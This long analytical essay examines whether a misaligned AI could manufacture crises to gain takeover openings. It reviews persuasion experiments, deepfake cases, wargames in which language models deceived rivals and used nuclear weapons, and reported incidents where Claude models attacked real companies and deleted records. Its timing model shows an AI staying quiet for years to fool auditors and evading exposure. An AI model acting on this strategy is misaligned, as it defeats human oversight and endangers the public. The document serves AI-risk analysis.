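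The AI's effect on opinions also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people whom Hackenburg and colleagues contacted again five to ten months later. Fading this slow hardly matters if an AI needs a manager to approve a server the same afternoon, though it would matter to a political party campaigning months before an election.

In these experiments, people had agreed to a conversation about the very subject on which the AI wanted to move them. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something closer to daily life. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups for eight weeks:

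- One group used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up.
- Another used the same chatbot without the hidden instruction.
- A third used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, and the single open conversation moved it by 21.

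The covert result is more relevant here, because an AI that openly campaigned for a state of emergency would prompt somebody to ask what it stood to gain. Openness may also make an AI less persuasive. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), an experiment with 1,500 people, found that a chatbot persuades less well when people learn that it intends to persuade them.

This result is compatible with the 21 points for an open conversation because the two experiments compare different things. The covert chatbot had to wait for its topic to come up, while the open one discussed it for the whole conversation. Velez and colleagues' comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of secrecy, and much of the gap could come from the shorter exposure. They conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because chatbots can't force users to debate.

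An AI system that people rely on for information could influence them without force. If a ministry's AI reads the security logs, the security team will ask it whether the network is under attack, and most of what they know will come from its answer. They won't already have a settled opinion, as people do about taxes. Neither experiment measured this kind of influence, which depends more on trust in a source than on argument.

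An AI can also argue openly while hiding that it is an AI. Over about four months, researchers at the University of Zurich ran AI accounts on a Reddit forum where users post opinions and invite others to change their minds, without telling the users or the moderators. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026), an analysis of the comments, describes 34 accounts that guessed users' age, gender and politics from their past posts and adapted to them. Some claimed professional authority or a personal trauma. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, 1,783 comments earned 137 of the marks that users give when a comment has changed their view, or about one for every thirteen comments. So AI accounts could pass as people for months and persuade some users, at least on a forum where everybody had come to argue.

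Writers disagree about how much AI persuasion happens outside experiments. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, found in experiments with 19,145 people that leading models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, asks why, if AI is so persuasive, nobody can see the effects even though every campaign and intelligence agency can use it. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, considers persuasion in the broad sense, which includes deception and building relationships, and places AI's ability somewhere between that of an ordinary person and that of an ordinary professional. Linch gives more weight to the modest effects seen outside experiments than to the experimental results.

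Tadepalli's argument works better against open campaigning than against covert influence, because a successful covert effort would leave little evidence. But a few hidden successes wouldn't mean that AI can persuade people reliably, as it would need to do to manufacture a crisis.

### False evidence and fake accounts

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans talk with an AI about a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The researchers told the AI to argue either for or against the theory, and allowed it to lie. It could raise belief substantially as well as lower it, and people it had misled trusted AI more afterwards than people it had talked out of the theory.

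Two other results from the same experiments are less useful to a forger. A later correction reversed the false belief, which fits the idea that a fabricated crisis lasts only until somebody checks. The AI's arguments for a conspiracy also had little effect on the mock social media posts that participants wrote, while its arguments against one had a large effect. If a false alarm convinces people one at a time and they don't pass it on, it would have trouble becoming a public emergency.

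Share prices are one of the few ways to measure the effect of a single fake. In May 2023, a picture of an explosion near the Pentagon, probably made with AI, spread on Twitter. American share prices fell by about 0.3% and recovered within minutes, after officials said there had been no explosion. Ten years earlier, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted one false sentence about explosions at the White House. Share prices fell by about 1% and recovered just as quickly. Two events can't prove much, but the sentence, which needed no AI and came from a trusted account, moved prices more than the picture did.

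The effects of fakes on conflicts and elections are harder to isolate. In March 2022 a fake video showed Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, telling his soldiers to surrender. His government had warned of such a video two weeks earlier, he answered it the same day, and the army fought on. Before Slovakia's election in September 2023, a fake recording appeared to catch the leader of a liberal party planning to rig the vote. The party came second, but the result alone doesn't show whether the recording reduced its vote, because there is no way to know how it would have done otherwise. All these fakes are old by the standards of AI, and a forger could make better ones now. But a better fake wouldn't have stopped officials at the Pentagon from checking the claim by looking outside.

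Fake accounts can also mislead officials by making a few people look like many. *AI bots are now trying to sabotage public health policies* (Sarwar, 2026) describes researchers' report of the first documented case of large-scale bot interference in a formal public health consultation, on proposals that included a ban on disposable vapes. Consultations are tempting targets because officials have promised to read the responses and usually let anyone submit one. Flooding a consultation doesn't create an emergency, but the same method might make a government think the public is angrier or more frightened than it is.

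People direct much of this activity. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in which people tried to use its Claude models for purposes including influence campaigns, surveillance and fraud. Such cases show that the tools are good enough for some people to want them, but they are poor evidence about what an AI would do to pursue its own goals.

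### Leaders in a simulated nuclear crisis

An agent that wants to provoke a conflict and benefit from it has to predict how frightened leaders will behave. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, tested something close to this by having GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games, with 329 turns in all. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's next move, announced a move, and then secretly chose its actual move. Both sides moved at the same time, with options that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

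The models deceived each other without being told to. At low stakes, Claude's actions matched its announcements 84% of the time, which built trust. Once the crisis turned nuclear, most of its actions were more aggressive than it had announced. In one game, GPT-5.2 showed restraint for 18 turns and then launched a large nuclear attack on a rival that had stopped expecting one.

The models' forecasts were good in games without a deadline, where Claude's missed by an average of 85 points on a scale that went up to 1,000. GPT-5.2 won none of its open-ended games, but it escalated sharply as deadlines approached and won six of the eight games that had them. Gemini once wrote that GPT-5.2's repeated bluffs might conceal preparations for a real strike, predicted that it would hold back anyway, and lost on that turn. The forecasts therefore failed when a rival was desperate and short of time, as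 leaders in a real crisis often are. This makes it risky to start a war on the assumption that it will stay small.

In a King's College London study of simulated crises played by AI models, at least one side made nuclear threats or gestures in every game, and both sides did in 95% of them. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, describe the alarming headlines that followed about "bloodthirsty" AI systems. *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (King's College London, 2026) makes clear that the 95% refers to signalling, not the use of weapons. Even so, each model fired tactical nuclear weapons in between 64% and 86% of its games. Only one model deliberately chose all-out nuclear war, and it did so once. No model made even a minimal concession.

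A simulation like this can show that a model can write a deceptive plan and carry it out over many turns, but not how human leaders would respond, because every opponent was another language model. Payne cites a 2024 comparison by Lamparth and colleagues, in which earlier models were more aggressive than national security experts and failed to adjust to different kinds of opponent. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) extends the comparison with people by giving six models and a group of business students the same four geopolitical simulations.

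The results may also depend on details that have little to do with strategy. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) notes that all of Payne's games were in English and investigates whether a model shows more restraint in another language, such as Japanese. The title of *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) suggests a deeper problem. A simulation is also a kind of test, so models may judge war differently in one than they would in real use.

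The biggest limitation of Payne's tournament as evidence about manufactured crises is that no model played the provoker. Each game began with two hostile powers already in a crisis, and the models played their leaders. A misaligned AI that wanted to provoke a war would start from an uneasy peace, as a hidden third party with no army of its own. The tournament does suggest that such an AI would need to do less if governments came to rely on advisers that never recommend a concession.

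### Access to other people's computers

Some of the evidence on computer access comes from real events. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September 2026, Anthropic examined four cases in which Claude models broke into the systems of outside organisations. All four happened during security exercises, where a model has to find a hidden piece of text on a practice machine. The models were told that there was no internet connection, but a set-up error had left one open.

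In the most serious case, a model called Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a real company's database. In another case, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target and deleted some of the company's records. Individual runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours, with no person guiding the model.

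When Anthropic published its first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, on 30 July 2026, it thought the cases were closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. It later changed its mind. Researchers reran the Mythos 5 case from various points, with stronger hints that the internet was real. The model more often acknowledged that it might do harm, but it kept attacking until the evidence was unmistakable.

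Anthropic now attributes the incidents to biased reasoning, in which a model reads the evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and to recklessness in pursuit of a task. It found no goals beyond the exercise, no cooperation between agents and no attempt to evade oversight. Anthropic is judging its own products, and the outside evaluator METR is investigating the same incidents, but the details support Anthropic's conclusions fairly well. One model stopped as soon as it recognised that its target was real, although it carried on in most reruns.

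The incidents are therefore good evidence that AI systems can gain access that nobody meant them to have, but not that any of these models wanted disorder. None of the models tried to alarm the public or benefit from the response, so none of the four incidents was a manufactured crisis. Anthropic also scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. But it was looking for models that had reached the internet, mostly during tests and training, so the scan can't show whether an AI has ever staged an emergency elsewhere.

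Anthropic tested whether its monitoring systems would have caught the incidents and raised a warning. Some would have, but a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the reasoning led the monitor to conclude that everything was simulated. The model needn't have planned to mislead the monitor, since a false account it had written for itself was enough to do so.

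### From separate skills to a whole plan

Suppose a plan needs an AI to get into a network, forge a report, convince an official, predict the government's response and stay hidden throughout. If the AI succeeds at each step 80% of the time, and the steps are independent, the whole plan works about one time in three. Each of the studies tested only one or two of these steps, usually with the others already in place. For example, Hackenburg and colleagues found the people for the AI to talk to, and Payne provided the crisis.

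Some steps are also much easier to practise than others. A model trying to break into a computer finds out within seconds whether it has succeeded, and it can try again many times. Forging reports is harder to practise, because an official who spots one forgery will read the next report more carefully. Tadepalli similarly distinguishes tasks with checkable answers from fuzzier ones, and treats persuasion as a rare fuzzy skill for which test scores can be compared with real-world results. If strong scores on persuasion tests haven't led to much influence, strong scores in a crisis game deserve some caution too.

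Current systems may be more capable than this suggests. The models used in the experiments have newer successors, and Linch thinks tests often fail to show everything a model can do. The steps may also not be independent, since an AI that already controlled the ministry's network could both forge the report and intercept the phone call that would expose it. The GitHub case from the UK AI Security Institute's tests combined malicious code with a fake identity, so it covered two of the steps on a very small scale.

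Most of this evidence doesn't show whether an AI would want to try, because people told the models to change opinions, lead a country or find the hidden text. In the studies that do reveal something about inclination, it varies with the setting. GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused to promote conspiracy theories to Costello and colleagues' participants, but in Payne's games it misled its rivals and used nuclear weapons. It may have treated the games as fiction, in which case its behaviour there is little evidence of what it would do to real people. But Mythos 5 also wrote that its surroundings were simulated, and the database it entered belonged to a real company.

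## Is opportunity independent of capability?

Claude Mythos 5 could reach the internet during its security exercise because somebody had set up the exercise incorrectly, an error the model did nothing to cause. But a model too weak to publish working software could have had the same connection and harmed nobody, so the opportunity depended on both luck and capability.

Suppose a ministry could run the same ten years many times, half the time with a weak AI system and half the time with a much more capable one. Both systems start with the same affordances, meaning their logins, permissions and budget. Opportunity is independent of capability if the two systems meet usable openings equally often on average, however far apart they are in capability. Let R(c, a) be the average number of usable openings a year for an agent with capability c and starting affordances a. Independence means that R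 does not depend on c when a is held fixed.

The test counts usable openings rather than crises. The ministry might suffer as many cyberattacks with either system, but R could still be higher for the capable one because it could use more of them. Opportunity can therefore depend on capability even if no AI ever causes a crisis.

### Four ways the rate can depend on capability

The most obvious way capability may increase opportunity is by letting an agent provoke or fake an emergency when a weaker one couldn't. Each success adds an opening that would not otherwise have existed. How much this increases opportunity is very uncertain, since the agent also has to get the response it wants and avoid exposure.

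A more capable agent may also be able to use a smaller crisis. Suppose shocks hit the ministry once every two years on average, all have a severity of at least 1, and the share above severity s is 1/s. A tenth of shocks are then above 10, so an agent that needs one that severe gets an opening once every twenty years on average. If better skills let it manage with any shock above 2, which half of them are, it gets one every four years. The agent then has five times as many openings, although it caused none of the shocks.

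The factor of five depends on the curve. If big shocks are rarer, so that the share of shocks larger than s is 1/s², the same improvement gives 25 times as many usable openings. The real curve for crises that would help an AI is unknown, so the direction of this effect is much more certain than its size.

Kittle's *On General and Non-General Abilities* (2022) gives a harmless example with the same structure. Marvin can memorise a shuffled pack of cards only while one particular song is playing, but Margot can do it to any music. If they share a room with a radio that neither controls, Margot will get far more chances to use her skill.

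Noticing an opening sooner has a similar effect. Suppose the ministry's lapses in supervision last anything up to ten days, with every length equally likely, and the AI needs three days to use one. If the AI takes five days to notice a lapse, it can use only those longer than eight days, or one in five. If it notices after a day, it can use those longer than four days, or three in five. The AI then gets usable openings three times as often, though again it hasn't changed how often supervision lapses.

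The remaining way requires no plan, because people use capable systems more, and wide use can make a society more fragile. *Converging Risks*, a report by the Federation of American Scientists (2026), describes a loop in which officials who rely on AI for analysis lose the ability to do it themselves and so rely on AI more. It also warns that military AI depends on commercial cloud services, power and communications, so a failure in one of them can spread to the rest. If nobody in a ministry remembers how to run the payroll by hand, an outage that used to delay it by an afternoon might delay it by a fortnight.

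This is harder to fit into the test, because an AI that works in a thousand offices usually has logins for all of them, and those logins are affordances. To hold affordances fixed, we could follow one copy of the AI with one mail account. If its ministry has become fragile because thousands of other copies do the work, that copy has more openings than it would have had in the old ministry, even with no extra access.

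Capability can also lower the rate. A better AI might stop more of the criminal gang's attacks, or help staff recover from them in hours. People may also watch a system more closely because they know how capable it is, as residents of the burglar's street installed floodlights against him. Either effect would make opportunity depend on capability, but in a reassuring direction. The increases and decreases could cancel out, but there is no reason to expect them to do so exactly.

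### When is it better to wait?

An agent that can create opportunities may still do better by waiting for one. A simple model makes the trade-off clearer, though all its numbers are invented.

Suppose outside events give an agent 0.05 usable openings a year, or one every twenty years on average. The agent can also try to create an opening itself, making one attempt a year at an unpredictable time. Each attempt has a 0.2 chance of producing a usable opening, a 0.6 chance of being exposed, and a 0.2 chance of failing unnoticed. If an attempt is exposed, people shut the agent down permanently.

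Let L be the total rate of openings from all sources, and D the rate of exposure. An agent that only waits has L = 0.05 and D = 0. An agent that makes openings can still use the outside ones, so it has L = 0.05 + 0.2 = 0.25 and D = 0.6. The chance that an agent gets an opening within T years, before anybody exposes it, is

L/(L + D) × (1 − e^(−(L + D)T))

The first part of the formula, L/(L + D), is the share of cases where the opening comes before the exposure. For the agent that makes openings, this share is 0.25/0.85, or 29%. The second part, 1 − e^(−(L + D)T), is the chance that an opening or an exposure has happened by year T. Openings and exposures together arrive at a rate of L + D, so the chance that neither has arrived by then is e^(−(L + D)T).

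| Strategy | L | D | Within 2 years | Within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only wait | 0.05 | 0 | 10% | 39% |
| Make openings throughout | 0.25 | 0.6 | 24% | 29% |
| Make openings, with no risk of exposure | 0.25 | 0 | 39% | 92% |
| Wait, then make openings in the last 2.2 years | 0.05, then 0.25 | 0, then 0.6 | 24% | 49% |

An agent that tries to create its own opening is more likely to get one within two years than an agent that waits for an outside crisis, but less likely within ten. Its early advantage is large because an outside crisis is unlikely to occur that soon. Within four years, however, it has either gotten an opening or been exposed in 97% of cases. Exposure comes first 71% of the time, so its chance of getting an opening never exceeds 29%. The waiting agent doesn't risk exposure, so its chance keeps growing and becomes the higher of the two after about seven years.

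An agent that can choose when to act does better than either. With these numbers, trying to make an opening is worth the risk only when the agent's chance of getting one by waiting a little longer has fallen below 25%, which happens when about 2.2 years remain. If the ministry plans to replace its AI in ten years, the AI's best plan is to do nothing for almost eight years and then start making openings, which works 49% of the time. During those first eight years, an auditor would see it meet openings at the same rate as a system that couldn't make a crisis at all, so a long quiet record would be weak evidence that it can't make openings.

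Capability can affect several of the model's parameters. Better forgeries might raise the 0.2, and better concealment might lower the 0.6 exposure rate. If concealment halves that rate to 0.3, making openings throughout the ten years works 45% of the time, more often than only waiting. With no exposure, making openings works 92% of the time.

The agent could reach the same 92% without manufacturing any crises. If outside shocks arrive once every two years and the agent learns to use those above severity 2, it gets 0.25 usable openings a year without risking exposure by creating them. The numbers were chosen to make the two routes match, so they don't show that real agents would gain equally from both. But the example shows that an agent could become much more dangerous by learning to use less severe shocks, without deceiving anyone about a crisis.

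The model leaves out a good deal. An opening isn't a takeover, and the agent may fail to exploit one. Real exposure rates would probably change after each attempt. The model also assumes that the agent cares only about getting an opening. In an essay on when an AI would have reason to seek power, Carlsmith lists several other things that would affect the choice:

- how satisfied the AI is with its best alternative that involves no power-seeking
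- how much it values the power it would get
- how much it dislikes what it would have to do along the way
- how much it wants to avoid a failed attempt

Carlsmith gives the example of an employee who could try to hack her company's payment system, with a 50% chance of getting away with about $10 million. Whether she tries depends partly on how much she likes her job. An AI that is fairly content with its work loses little by waiting, and one that strongly dislikes deceiving people might wait for an outside crisis even if manufacturing one were more likely to succeed.

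### A precedent in terrorism risk

Terrorism researchers have argued about whether to treat an attacker's chances as separate from the attacker. Several methods for deciding which American infrastructure to protect multiply threat (how likely an attack is) by vulnerability (how likely it is to succeed) and consequence (how much harm it would do). Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, objected that this formula leaves out correlations between the three. Cox also objected that the formula assigns probabilities to the actions of intelligent opponents, who adapt to what they learn, instead of modelling how they pursue their goals.

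An analyst of AI could make the same mistake by multiplying how often a system misbehaves by how often misbehaviour would succeed. Suppose one week in ten is a crisis week, and an attempt to seize control of the ministry's network succeeds half the time in crisis weeks and never in others. The average chance of success is 5%. A faulty system makes an attempt in 20% of weeks, at random. A patient one makes an attempt in every crisis week and no others, which is 10% of weeks. Multiplying the averages gives the correct weekly risk for the faulty system, 1%, but it gives 0.5% for the patient one, whose real risk is 5%.

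The product therefore ranks the two systems in the wrong order. This example is tiny and artificial, but one small counterexample is enough to disprove a general claim, as Brown and Cox (2011) point out in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*. If correlation can reverse a ranking, analysts have to check for it before they can trust the product.

In *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (2011), Brown and Cox explain how such correlations arise. In one of their examples, an attacker checks each day how likely an attack would be to succeed and acts only when the probability passes a threshold. A patient attacker sets a high threshold, waits longer and succeeds more often. The probability that an attack succeeds "given that it occurs" therefore depends on the attacker's threshold as well as the target.

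Another attacker reads the defender's risk assessment, which ranks five possible attacks from most to least likely. He picks the middle one because he expects the defender to be ready for the top two and thinks the bottom two would be too hard. Whatever order the experts choose, he will never carry out the attacks they rank as most likely. Unlike an earthquake, the ministry's AI might be able to read the forecast, in this case the auditor's list of dangerous weeks, and change its plans in response.

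Better information can also increase an attacker's success without any change in the targets. Brown and Cox imagine a choice between attack A, which has a 30% chance of working, and attack B, which has a 60% chance. An attacker with no further information chooses B and succeeds 60% of the time. If he can find out beforehand whether each would work, he succeeds whenever at least one would, which is 72% of the time, and he never makes a failed attempt. An AI that has to avoid exposure might benefit more from avoiding failed attempts than from succeeding more often.

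Analysts disagreed about how far to take these criticisms. Ezell, who had defended the use of probabilities, replied that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know. Brown and Cox answered that analysts can't account for knowledge they don't have. The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) agreed that an intelligent adversary makes the three factors depend on each other, so analysts need their joint probability rather than a simple product. But it reported that some experts still saw a place for traditional methods when the attack scenario was narrow enough. It also reported that nobody had yet developed full game-theoretic models for problems of realistic complexity.

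Cox instead recommends a two-level model, in which the defender predicts the attacker's best response to each possible defence and then chooses a defence with those responses in mind. In the ministry, this would mean asking what the AI would do if emergencies suspended the approval rule for new servers, and if they didn't.

This precedent is strong evidence against multiplying capability by opportunity as though they were unrelated. It is weaker evidence about manufactured crises, because the attackers in these examples choose among weaknesses that already exist. The Federation of American Scientists applies the three-part formula to AI and repeats the warning that its terms aren't independent. It adds that with autonomous systems a weakness can produce the threat. For example, poor training or oversight could create an attacker by letting an AI develop goals that conflict with its developer's.

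### Does making an opening require an earlier opening?

A sceptic could object that an AI needs access to create an opening. The ministry's AI can't raise a convincing false alarm unless it can reach the security team, and it can't cause an outage unless it can reach the servers. If it had that access from the start, its affordances explain the opening at least as well as its capability does. If it didn't, it needed an earlier opening to get the access, and the same question arises about that opening. Since the chain can't go back forever, it must begin with something the AI didn't make, either an affordance that people gave it or an opening that came from outside.

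This regress argument is sound, but it doesn't show how large the starting point has to be. Suppose an AI begins with one unit of access and needs 1,000 to make a usable opening. If it can triple its access at each step, it needs seven steps, and if each step has an 80% chance of success, all seven succeed 21% of the time. A more capable AI that gains tenfold at each step needs only three steps, and with the same 80% chance per step, all three succeed 51% of the time. Both AIs began with one unit, so the difference is due entirely to capability.

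People can also supply the means. Almost every AI system in use can send text to somebody, and that person may have access that the system lacks. Sharkey and colleagues' dangerous system, whose only contact with the world was a terminal, needed only a researcher it could persuade. The chain then starts with an affordance, sending text, that its developers couldn't have removed without making the system useless. Persuasion may still fail, since a technician told to refuse every such request is a much harder target than the volunteers in persuasion experiments.

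The regress argument holds completely for an agent with no affordances. The rate of usable openings for a model in cold storage is zero, however capable the model is. The argument also partly holds for an agent whose starting access is so limited, or so closely watched, that no first step is worth the risk of exposure. The effect of capability on opportunity therefore depends on affordances. The same improvement in a model could leave R unchanged in one deployment and multiply it in another.

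### Is an opening the agent can make part of its power?

Some of the disagreement about independence is over what counts as power. Philosophers have studied a similar question about what people can do. J. L. Austin, in *Ifs and Cans* (1956), noticed that "he can" may mean that somebody has the ability, that he has the chance, or that he has both and "really actually fully can here and now" (quoted in Kittle). Kittle lists Anthony Kenny among the many philosophers who have since made the same distinction. Alfred Mele gives the example of his own golf. He is able to play, though he hasn't for years, but he isn't able to play just now because he is in his office, which doesn't have room for a golf course.

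The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) would describe Mele as having the general ability to golf but lacking the specific one. Philosophers disagree about which kind of ability is more basic. Some treat a specific ability as a general ability plus something more, such as an opportunity. Others treat a general ability as having the specific one in a certain range of circumstances. On either account, ability and opportunity are different, but they can still affect each other.

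Mele could presumably leave his office, drive to a course and be playing within an hour or two. He has no opportunity to golf right now, but he has one this afternoon because he can drive. A better golfer in a prison cell has no such opportunity. Unless the period is very short, Mele's circumstances depend partly on what else he is able to do.

The same ambiguity affects AI. Suppose a far more powerful successor to the ministry's system would certainly fail if it tried to take control of the country in an ordinary week. But if it set out on Monday to start a crisis by Friday, it would succeed nine times in ten, and it could take control in nine out of ten such crises. On Monday, it has no chance of taking control if we consider only what it could do at that moment, but an 81% chance if we consider whole plans, because starting the crisis is the first part of the plan.

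Ability rarely requires certainty of success, so an 81% chance can be enough. Austin describes missing a very short putt and being annoyed because he could have holed it in those same conditions. He tried and missed, but that needn't convince him that he lacked the ability.

Carlsmith defines a decisive strategic advantage by whether an AI would succeed if it tried, which leaves open what counts as trying. His essay on the incentives for power-seeking suggests a broad reading that includes creating the opportunity. It describes the "path" as what an AI needs to do to reach and secure power, and a manufactured crisis could easily be part of that. On this reading, the ability to create an opening is already part of the AI's power before the crisis begins. If "trying" means acting at once, the AI gains that power only once the crisis is under way.

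The whole-plan view can hide the difference between arranging to win and becoming more capable, as a case Kittle discusses shows. A kidnapper drugs and hobbles a tennis champion, then finds a mediocre player to beat her. The mediocre player can beat the champion in that condition, but not in general. If the player did the kidnapping himself, he could arrange to win, but he wouldn't be any better at tennis. His success would depend on nobody stopping the kidnapping, just as the AI's success depends on nobody exposing its crisis between Monday and Friday.

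Using both views is therefore reasonable. Whole plans are the right measure of whether people's safety already depends on what the AI chooses to do. Single moments are more useful for deciding when to remove its access, since a plan that takes a week can still fail partway through.

As with protest movements, a choice of definition can settle the question without changing any facts. Someone who judges by whole plans can reserve the word "opportunity" for outside events, which makes the supply of opportunities independent of the agent by definition. A crisis the system creates then counts as part of its capability, but the system in the example would still have an 81% chance of taking control.

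### How much of opportunity is left over?

Full independence is very hard to defend. It requires the rate R to stay exactly the same as capability rises, but a more capable agent can almost certainly use smaller and shorter openings, which is enough to raise R. This argument doesn't assume that the agent can forge intelligence or engineer viruses.

Someone who thinks opportunity is independent of capability could make the weaker claim that capability affects only how many crises an agent can use, not how many occur. This is more plausible, and it may describe most current AI systems fairly well, since there is no clear case of one deliberately manufacturing an emergency to benefit from the response. But the claim depends on how much capability affects the number of crises, and people with enough power have created their own opportunities. To defend it for much more capable systems, one would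 have to argue that they will keep failing to get the response they need, or that the chance of exposure will keep making the attempt not worth the risk.

Opportunity also depends on the state of the world, so it doesn't reduce fully to capability and affordances either. Gerling's study of 39 countries in sub-Saharan Africa suggests that droughts, which the plotters didn't cause, made coup attempts more likely, mainly in the west of the region. Two copies of the same AI with the same access could have very different prospects if a gang attacked one copy's ministry but not the other's. Even the agent that waits and then makes openings in its last 2.2 years owes much of its success to luck. Of its 49% chance of success over ten years, about 36 percentage points come from outside openings and 14 from openings it makes (the parts add to 50 because of rounding).

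The arguments and evidence best fit the view that opportunity depends partly on capability. Capability affects how many openings an agent can use. It probably also has a smaller effect on how many exist, though this is much less certain. Affordances limit both effects, and outside events still matter.

An agent would depend less on outside events as it became more capable. A weak agent has to wait for a crisis because it can't cause one that would help it. An agent strong enough to succeed under ordinary conditions wouldn't need a crisis at all, so opportunity would hardly matter as a separate factor. Manufactured crises matter most between those levels, where an agent can cause a useful crisis but can't yet win without one. It is unclear how wide that range is, or whether a real system would stay in it for long. Clymer's U3 was probably already past it, since it expected to win without the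 war it started.

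## What changes in AI risk arguments if openings can be made?

Many arguments about AI risk still hold if an AI's opportunities depend partly on its capabilities, but others fail if there is even slight dependence. Each argument therefore needs to be checked for how much dependence would make it fail.

### Probability estimates

Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 0.5 probability that, in the next few years, somebody will build a misaligned AI that would take power if it got a usable opening. The analyst puts the probability of an opening at 0.2, based on how often wars, pandemics and large cyberattacks have happened in the past. Multiplying the two gives 0.1.

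But the 0.2 comes from years when no such AI existed. The estimate should use the probability of an opening in a future where the AI exists. If that is 0.6, because the AI can use smaller crises and sometimes make its own, the answer is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. Correcting the overall frequency of openings would still give too low an answer. If the probability is 0.6 in futures with the AI and 0.2 in those without it, the overall frequency is 0.4, and 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2.

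Dependence can also lower the risk. A dangerous AI might try to create an opening too early, with a clumsy forgery, and people might shut it down before any outside crisis arrived. The probability of an opening given such an AI could then be 0.05, and the answer would fall to 0.025. Exposure might also reduce the 0.5, if it persuaded developers not to build similar systems. Much depends on how skilled the first AI systems willing to try are at creating an opening.

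Any dependence makes the multiplication wrong, but a small amount hardly matters. If the 0.2 should have been 0.22, the answer rises from 0.1 to 0.11, a trivial change compared with how much people disagree about the 0.5. The upward correction is also limited, because no probability can exceed 1. An analyst who started with 0.2 could be too low by a factor of five at most, and one who started with 0.8 by a factor of 1.25. The possibility of manufactured crises should therefore mainly raise the estimates of people who thought an opening was unlikely. It makes no difference to a scenario like Christiano's recent one, where the AI systems win without a crisis.

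### Timing

Christiano's 2019 essay places the catastrophe in a period of heightened vulnerability. Such periods are rare, so an AI that depends on one may wait a long time. If shocks large enough for a particular AI arrive at random, once every twenty years on average, there is an even chance that none comes in the next fourteen. An AI that can create an opening doesn't have to wait, so the frequency of wars and pandemics no longer limits how soon the danger begins.

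The scarcity of openings is no longer reassuring if AI systems have even a little influence over when openings occur. Nearly every system could be very bad at creating crises, and scarcity would still fail as a limit if one system could create a single opening and judged it worth the risk of exposure.

If all openings came from outside, people would know when to be careful. A government could treat a declaration of war as the signal to cut AI systems' access and have more people monitor them. But an AI that can make its own opening may get to choose whether to act in an ordinary week. Carlsmith's first critical try could then pass unnoticed if the AI decides against acting.

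If an AI could create its own opening, outside crises would still be a signal worth acting on, since they would keep happening. But a year without a crisis would be weaker evidence that the dangerous period hasn't started.

### Can gradual testing bridge the gap?

Yudkowsky has long argued about the gap between failures people can observe and failures that kill the observers. Developers can study an AI's mistakes while it is too weak to take over, but their safety methods then have to work the first time they are used on an AI strong enough to do so. Yudkowsky supposes, for example, that two dozen things change between the two situations. Careful people have already seen early signs of twelve. They guess six more and deliberately produce them where failure is survivable. The last six surprise them, a third of their methods fail, and everyone dies.

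Clymer, who wrote the story about U3, thinks a takeover is plausible but doesn't accept this degree of confidence. In *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, he argues that developers could cross the gap in steps. They could first train AI agents on research tasks that take a human expert twelve months, where they can still check whether the agents followed instructions. They could then ask those agents to build a system that people can trust with twenty-four-month tasks, and so on.

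The weaker agents need a way to supervise a stronger one. Clymer suggests that many of them could work together to grade it. They could also give it problems that only they have the answers to, such as forecasting questions about events that have already happened. Each generation would only have to align agents slightly more capable than itself.

Readers of the essay objected that this assumes the hard part is already solved. One recalled an early experiment in which human raters trained a simulated robot hand to hold a ball. The hand learned to look as if it was holding the ball, because that was easier and the raters couldn't tell the difference. An AI's arguments for the safety of its successor might fool people in the same way. Clymer replied that people do have to align some AI system themselves, but that system doesn't need to be much smarter than they are or do much more work than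 they can evaluate.

Manufactured openings matter to both arguments, though neither involves a crisis. Clymer's steps are small partly because developers decide when an AI gets more access. He accepts that putting AI systems in charge of an autonomous military and telling them to do what they think best would be totally different from anything in their training. A manufactured war might cause that deployment at a time the developers didn't choose. It would also change many things at once. In one afternoon, the ministry's AI might go from scheduling maintenance under supervision to running the whole network unsupervised.

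An AI that wants to make an opening has to start by misbehaving in ordinary conditions, perhaps by exaggerating a report, and developers could observe this, whereas an AI that waits for an outside war can behave perfectly until the war comes. Clymer makes a similar point about research agents that are already able to take over. They would have to disobey instructions on a task much like the ones they were trained on, and he thinks good training would probably carry over to that task.

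Testers can safely reproduce the first step an AI might take to create its own opportunity. Usually they stage a tempting opportunity and watch whether the AI takes it. They could instead simulate an ordinary week in which the AI can report problems and an alarm would suspend one of its rules, then watch whether it tries to create an opportunity, for example by raising a false alarm. An AI that is suspicious enough of being tested might do neither, in which case its good behaviour would prove little.

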